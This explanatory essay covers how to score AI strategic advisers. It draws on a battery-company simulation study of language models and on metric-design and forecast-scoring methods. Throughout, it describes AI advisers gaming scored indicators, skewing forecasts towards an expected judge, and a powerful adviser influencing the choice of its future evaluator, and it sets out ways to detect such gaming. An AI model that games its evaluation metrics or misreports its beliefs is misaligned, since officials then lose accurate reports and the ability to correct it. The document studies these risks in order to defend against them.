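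### Eight simulated years at a battery company

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which a manager runs a company for eight years and earlier decisions affect later results. At the start, an established type of battery provides about 80% of revenue, and a newer technology provides the rest. Each year the manager sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery. Sales of the newer one can grow very fast, but only after several years of investment.

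To stop the models from recalling published solutions, Allen and McDonald changed the company and product names and rewrote the background. They gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the newer technology, which was a rough measure of the company's prospects.

Performance rose across generations of models and then fell. Several models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students. Later models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below that average. They earned high profits but invested little in the newer technology, and the company often dismissed them early because of losses or poor sales forecasts. They also favored profit in an easier version in which the company could not dismiss them.

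An official who judged the models by profit alone would have chosen some that left the company poorly prepared for the future. General benchmarks would also have misled the official. Up to o4-mini, models that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions tended to do better in the simulation, but the relationship reversed among the most advanced models.

The researchers judged that final-year revenue from the new technology deserved one-third of the weight in the overall score. The standard instructions did not specify which goal mattered most, so concentrating on profit was a defensible interpretation. Allen and McDonald therefore ran another test in which they explicitly told the models to focus on the new technology.

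Under the new instructions, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the best models had under the original ones. o3-mini fell from the best overall score to a much lower one. It put so much money into the newer technology that the core business became unprofitable, and it lost the job much earlier. This happened without retraining, which shows that a stated goal can strongly affect some deployed systems. A government that told its adviser to focus on reducing incidents could get a similarly one-sided recommendation.

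Eight simulated years resemble long-run strategy more than a few weeks of fundraising do, because early choices limit later ones. But the designers fixed the market's behaviour in advance, and the company faced only one foreseeable kind of change. Real AI policy could alter how companies compete, what governments can observe and which outcomes people value. The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is a poor guide to the advisers available in late 2026.

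No published experiment appears to have trained AI advisers on a near-term strategic indicator and then measured the later outcome it was meant to represent. The studies of reward models and coding agents described earlier trained systems on proxies, but they could measure the real goal, or a close substitute, straight away. The Back Bay Battery study measured later results without training the models on earlier ones.

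Researchers could combine the two designs by training some copies of a model on a simulated company's profit after three years and others on its position after eight. They could then compare both groups with the original model in new simulated companies. Each company would need different market conditions, or the models might memorise when to switch technologies. If the first group earned more by year three but did worse by year eight, researchers could vary the amount of training to find out when the indicator stopped helping.

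## Scoring methods meant to keep indicators valid

Officials who must review an AI adviser in 2030 can't wait for experiments on how training makes an indicator less valid, so they need a scoring system that resists exploitation from the start. They could protect the near-term indicators they already have, or score the adviser's long-range forecasts against someone else's judgement.

### Four devices for protecting a score

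*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) describes four ways to make a measure harder to game: diversification, secrecy, randomisation and choosing the measure after the fact. Manheim developed them further in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023). He relies on reasoning and examples from schools, companies and universities, so he explains how each method could help but not by how much.

Diversification means using several measures, so that people have less reason to neglect whatever one measure leaves out. Even a rough measure of an omitted factor can help. In the licensing case, officials could add a measure of preparation for rare disasters to the incident count. The surrogate index combines measures using weights derived from past data, but without long-run data on AI, officials would have to choose the weights themselves. Each new measure also creates new loopholes.

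Keeping a measure secret works for school exams because pupils know the subject but not the questions. Secrecy fails if people don't understand the goal well enough to pursue it without knowing the measure. It also becomes less effective as people receive their scores, so Manheim suggests using a secret measure once and then replacing it. Officials who know the measure may also leak it, especially if their own careers depend on good results.

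Officials can also choose the measure after everyone has acted, which lets them ignore any indicator that someone has gamed. But they might then pick whichever indicator makes their favourite adviser look best. Manheim suggests limiting this risk by publishing the full list of indicators in advance and letting an uninvolved third party drop some or change their weights.

Dropping forecasting questions because of their results can reward advisers for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an adviser believes an event is 70% likely, but when such events don't happen, officials tend to find the result unfair and drop the question half the time. The event then happens in 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15) = 82% of the remaining questions, so the adviser does best by reporting 82%. Officials should therefore drop a question only on evidence of gaming, whatever its result.

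### Twenty indicators, or four at random

Randomisation makes it uncertain which indicators will count. Suppose officials have 20 indicators, each scored from 0 to 100, and a developer can inflate one of them by a point without making AI any safer. If officials average all 20, the developer gains one twentieth of a point. If they instead draw four at random after the developer has acted, there is a 4 in 20 chance that they draw the inflated one, which would then raise the average of the four by a quarter of a point:

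4/20 × 1/4 = 1/20

The expected reward is the same, but the draw requires only four careful measurements. With 20 days for investigation, officials could spend one day on each of the 20 indicators or five days on each of the four drawn. If a five-day investigation would expose inflation 80% of the time and a one-day check never would, the draw cuts the expected reward from inflating an indicator from 0.05 points to 0.01.

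*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods for getting honest answers when nobody can check them. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty even if an answer has only some chance of being scored. A government could therefore ask its adviser 500 forecasting questions and pay investigators to resolve a random 50.

Scoring advisers on a random subset of indicators adds luck to their scores. If an adviser's results on the 20 indicators have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four random ones has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points from the draw alone. Using the same four for every adviser removes some of this luck, though people may still see the system as unfair.

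Averaging all 20 indicators or drawing four of them doesn't help if one trick moves them all. An adviser might learn a style of writing that misleads the graders, or a ministry might narrow a definition that every indicator uses. If each indicator rises by a point, the average of all 20 and the average of any four also rise by a point. Manheim similarly argues that testing pupils in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat on every test.

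The score is harder to game when doing so takes many different tricks, so officials should choose indicators with different data sources, definitions and graders. Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", in which people imagine how they would exploit a measure before anyone adopts it. If this exercise turns up two tricks that together raise all 20 indicators, the list offers little more protection than two indicators would.

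### Scoring a forecast against a later forecast

All four devices still leave officials with near-term indicators whose link to 2100 is uncertain. *Chained scoring* instead asks about 2100 directly. In 2026 the adviser gives the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. In 2030 a different forecaster, who knows everything the adviser knew plus what people have learned since, answers the same question. Officials score the 2026 forecast by its distance from the 2030 one, then score the 2030 forecast against another in 2034, and so on.

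This can reward honesty because a consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Suppose the adviser puts the risk at 6%. It sees a 30% chance that events by 2030 will raise a well-informed estimate to 13%, and a 70% chance that they will lower it to 3%:

0.3 × 13% + 0.7 × 3% = 6%

If the average had come to 8%, the adviser would already have reason to raise its estimate to 8%. Now let q be the adviser's reported forecast and r the forecast made in 2030. The expected squared gap is:

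E[(q − r)²] = Var(r) + (q − E[r])²

The adviser can't change Var(r), the spread of possible later forecasts, so it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting q = E[r], its honest estimate of 6%. The expected penalty is then 0.0021, compared with 0.0030 if it reports 3%, the more likely later forecast.

According to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), this equality requires both forecasters to start from the same background beliefs, and the later one to see and believe the earlier report. If the adviser expects a sceptic to make the 2030 forecast, it can score better by shifting its answer towards the sceptic's view. In the conditional trees study, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk nearly quadrupled in less than a year, mostly because two people changed their minds. A score could therefore depend heavily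 on who makes the later forecast.

Like joint scoring, chained scoring can't expose an error that both forecasters share. If both forecasts are wrong by the same amount, b, the gap between them is:

(q + b) − (r + b) = q − r

The error cancels, and the adviser gets the same score as if it had made no mistake. If someone discovers the problem in 2034, the 2030 forecaster loses points, but the government has already rewarded the 2026 adviser and perhaps trained that adviser's successor on the result.

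A chain of forecasts can reveal predictable drift. If later forecasts on 100 unrelated long-range questions are usually lower than the adviser's, the adviser's forecasts were probably too high. The questions need to be unrelated because one surprise about AI, for example, could move every AI forecast in the same direction.

A faster version scores an AI forecaster against the current average forecast on a public platform. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* suggests that an AI matching this average exactly would probably rank among the top 5% of individuals. But the AI could get a perfect score by looking up the average and repeating it, and could never raise its score by being more accurate than the crowd. An adviser scored against a forecast that will be made in 2030 can't copy it this way, because it doesn't exist yet.

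### Predicting another group's judgement

Reciprocal scoring gives feedback within days and still prevents simple copying. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more for being closer to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on. Organisers can also pay the prize straight away. This matters for questions about catastrophe because, as Lehmann points out, a reward due after a catastrophe has little appeal.

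Inaccurate answers can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Once the others have settled on a number, nobody gains by giving a different one. The researchers argue that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, and if everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

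The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly offered them prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, or prizes awarded by lottery.

| Group | Error in central forecast | Error across the full range |
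|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

*Median standardised error, from Karger and colleagues. Lower is better.*

People who tried to match the panel made central forecasts about as accurate as those of people who tried to match reality (p = 0.40), and both groups were more accurate than the group whose prizes depended on luck. When the researchers also counted the extreme values that participants gave for each question, the people matching the panel did slightly worse than those matching reality (p = 0.03).

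Lehmann objects that this experiment did not test two groups predicting each other. Participants may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, in which case they had almost the same task under either prize. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so their forecasts were tied to real events in a way that no panel's forecasts for 2100 could be. All the questions also resolved within four weeks.

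A second study came closer to policy advice. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first under existing policies and then under each of 13 alternatives, such as a mask mandate or closing schools. The teams' rankings of the policies by how many lives they would save in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their true beliefs, while the other seven admitted they sometimes had not.

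Despite that agreement, the forecasts were too low. The combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the actual count had reached nearly 317,000 by late September. The teams could still have ranked the policies correctly, because underestimating total deaths need not change which policy saves more lives. Later research supported their low ranking for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to the three-week stay-at-home order, which they had judged the best single policy.

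Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. Rewarding agreement can also discourage people from reporting what only they know. In Lehmann's example, a game pays two players for describing a picture in the same words. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An adviser that notices a neglected danger from AI would face the same choice.

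Karger and colleagues reply that large teams are less likely to miss information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the other team is 50 copies of one AI system that all read the same sources, either all of them or none would find the article, and the chance of missing it would stay at 90%. Reciprocal scoring among AI advisers therefore needs systems with substantially different training and information.

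One way to tie agreement among forecasters to actual outcomes is to reward explanations that improve other people's forecasts on questions that do resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would let each team read the other's reasoning and measure how much its Brier scores change. If an explanation moves a forecast from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.16, so the explanation earns 0.20; it loses 0.20 if the event does not happen. This would penalise persuasive but misleading arguments, though only on subjects where outcomes are known soon enough to score.

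### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and earlier forecasters earn money for moving the estimate towards it. If the previous forecast was p, a forecaster changes it to q and the final forecast is r, the payment is:

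r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Someone who raises the estimated risk from 5% to 10% earns about 0.036 units if the final forecast is 12% and loses about 0.024 if it is 4%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so people are not rewarded for all giving the same thoughtless answer.

A forecaster might still try to mislead the person whose forecast will decide the payment. To prevent this, the market scores only forecasters with enough people after them and pays the last few a fixed fee. New information from the later forecasters gradually outweighs a false report. If each person has an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time, then by the paper's formula 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the expected distortion below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, 149 are needed.

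Clues about AI in 2100 are probably weak, and many forecasters will have got theirs from the same few reports. The proof also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have seen. That poorly describes the worried specialists and sceptical superforecasters, who discussed AI risk for months and still disagreed. If the participants share a starting belief and it is wrong, the market can settle on a badly mistaken estimate and pay everyone who moved towards it.

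Srinivasan and colleagues offer a theory and call for experiments. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is too sparse and weak to recommend them for policy yet. He thinks the main obstacle is complexity, because people who don't understand how their answers affect their rewards won't respond to the incentive. AI advisers might understand the rules better than people do, but might also be better at finding profitable ways to break them.

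### A future AI as judge

Officials could instead wait for a better evaluator to rate a strategy. An AI system or a person would recommend the strategy today, and everyone would agree that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years will rate it numerically. Alternatively, they could agree to wait until some AI system meets a set standard of trustworthiness. Current forecasting systems would predict the rating, giving officials a provisional score immediately.

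The judge could examine the whole recommendation, including its tradeoffs and any overlooked options, which an incident count leaves out. It would also know what had happened since. But in 2036 it still could not observe outcomes in 2100, or what would have happened if the government had rejected the advice, so its rating would be another opinion, though perhaps a much better one.

The method depends on the future system that will judge the advice. If that system was trained on the present adviser's writing, or by the same company, it might share the adviser's mistakes. An adviser rewarded for a high predicted rating would learn to recommend whatever the judge is likely to rate highly. Since nobody yet knows which system will be the most trusted in 2036, a powerful adviser might also gain by influencing that choice.

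*My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* suggests that standard AI forecasting systems, which anyone could run, might settle subjective questions. Naming one of them as the judge now would prevent later arguments about which to use. But developers would then have years to study its weaknesses, and it would not improve as AI does. A compromise would be to set the selection procedure now, require judges from several independent developers, and publish how much their ratings differ.

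Researchers could run a partial test on historical advice by giving a judge policy recommendations from 1990 and evidence up to 2000, asking it to rate them, and checking whether the highly rated ones had worked out better by 2025. The judge would have to be a model trained only on text from before 2000, because current systems have been trained on text about what happened later. The AI systems that Bosse and colleagues used were fairly reliable at resolving short factual questions, but that is weak evidence of how well they would judge a strategy.

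### Retirement rules and unscored checks

Any method officials choose may stop working. Manheim recommends setting a review date for every measure and naming events that would trigger an earlier review. For the incident count, officials could agree in 2026 to retire it if the legal definition of "serious" changes, if audits find that more than one developer in ten has hidden an incident, or if the count falls for two years while audits of AI systems' logs find more dangerous behaviour. Writing these conditions down early matters because an adviser with a good score and the ministry that chose it will both want to keep a flattering indicator.

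To detect gaming, officials can track some indicators that never count toward the score. Suppose they randomly choose 20 of 24 similar indicators to score and leave the other four unscored. After two years, the scored indicators have improved by 12 points on average and the unscored ones by three. The nine-point gap suggests that the adviser or the developers have concentrated on the scored indicators, either by cheating or by shifting real effort toward them.

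Four checks are too few to be sure. If changes in individual indicators have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap has a standard error of:

10 × √(1/20 + 1/4) ≈ 5.5 points

A nine-point gap could then easily be due to chance. With 20 unscored indicators, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and the same gap would be convincing. But a trick that raises every indicator would leave no gap, so some checks should be of a different kind, such as an in-depth investigation of a few randomly chosen developers.

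Indicators that start out unscored tend to end up being used for scoring. Britain introduced a phonics check for six-year-olds to find children who might struggle with reading, but according to Manheim it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. AI developers could make the same change without announcing it, if they run unscored checks on each new version of an adviser and release only a version that passes. After enough rejected versions, a good result may mean only that the developers kept trying. Whoever runs the checks should therefore be independent of the developers and report as little detail to them as possible.

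A published retirement rule can become a target as well. When regulators limited how many hours airline crews could work and required airlines to record them, airlines tried to schedule crews close to the limit. An adviser that knew officials would retire an indicator at a ten-point gap would have a similar reason to keep the gap at nine. Officials could publish the kind of evidence that would lead them to retire an indicator but leave the exact threshold with an outside auditor, who would record it before the first results arrive.
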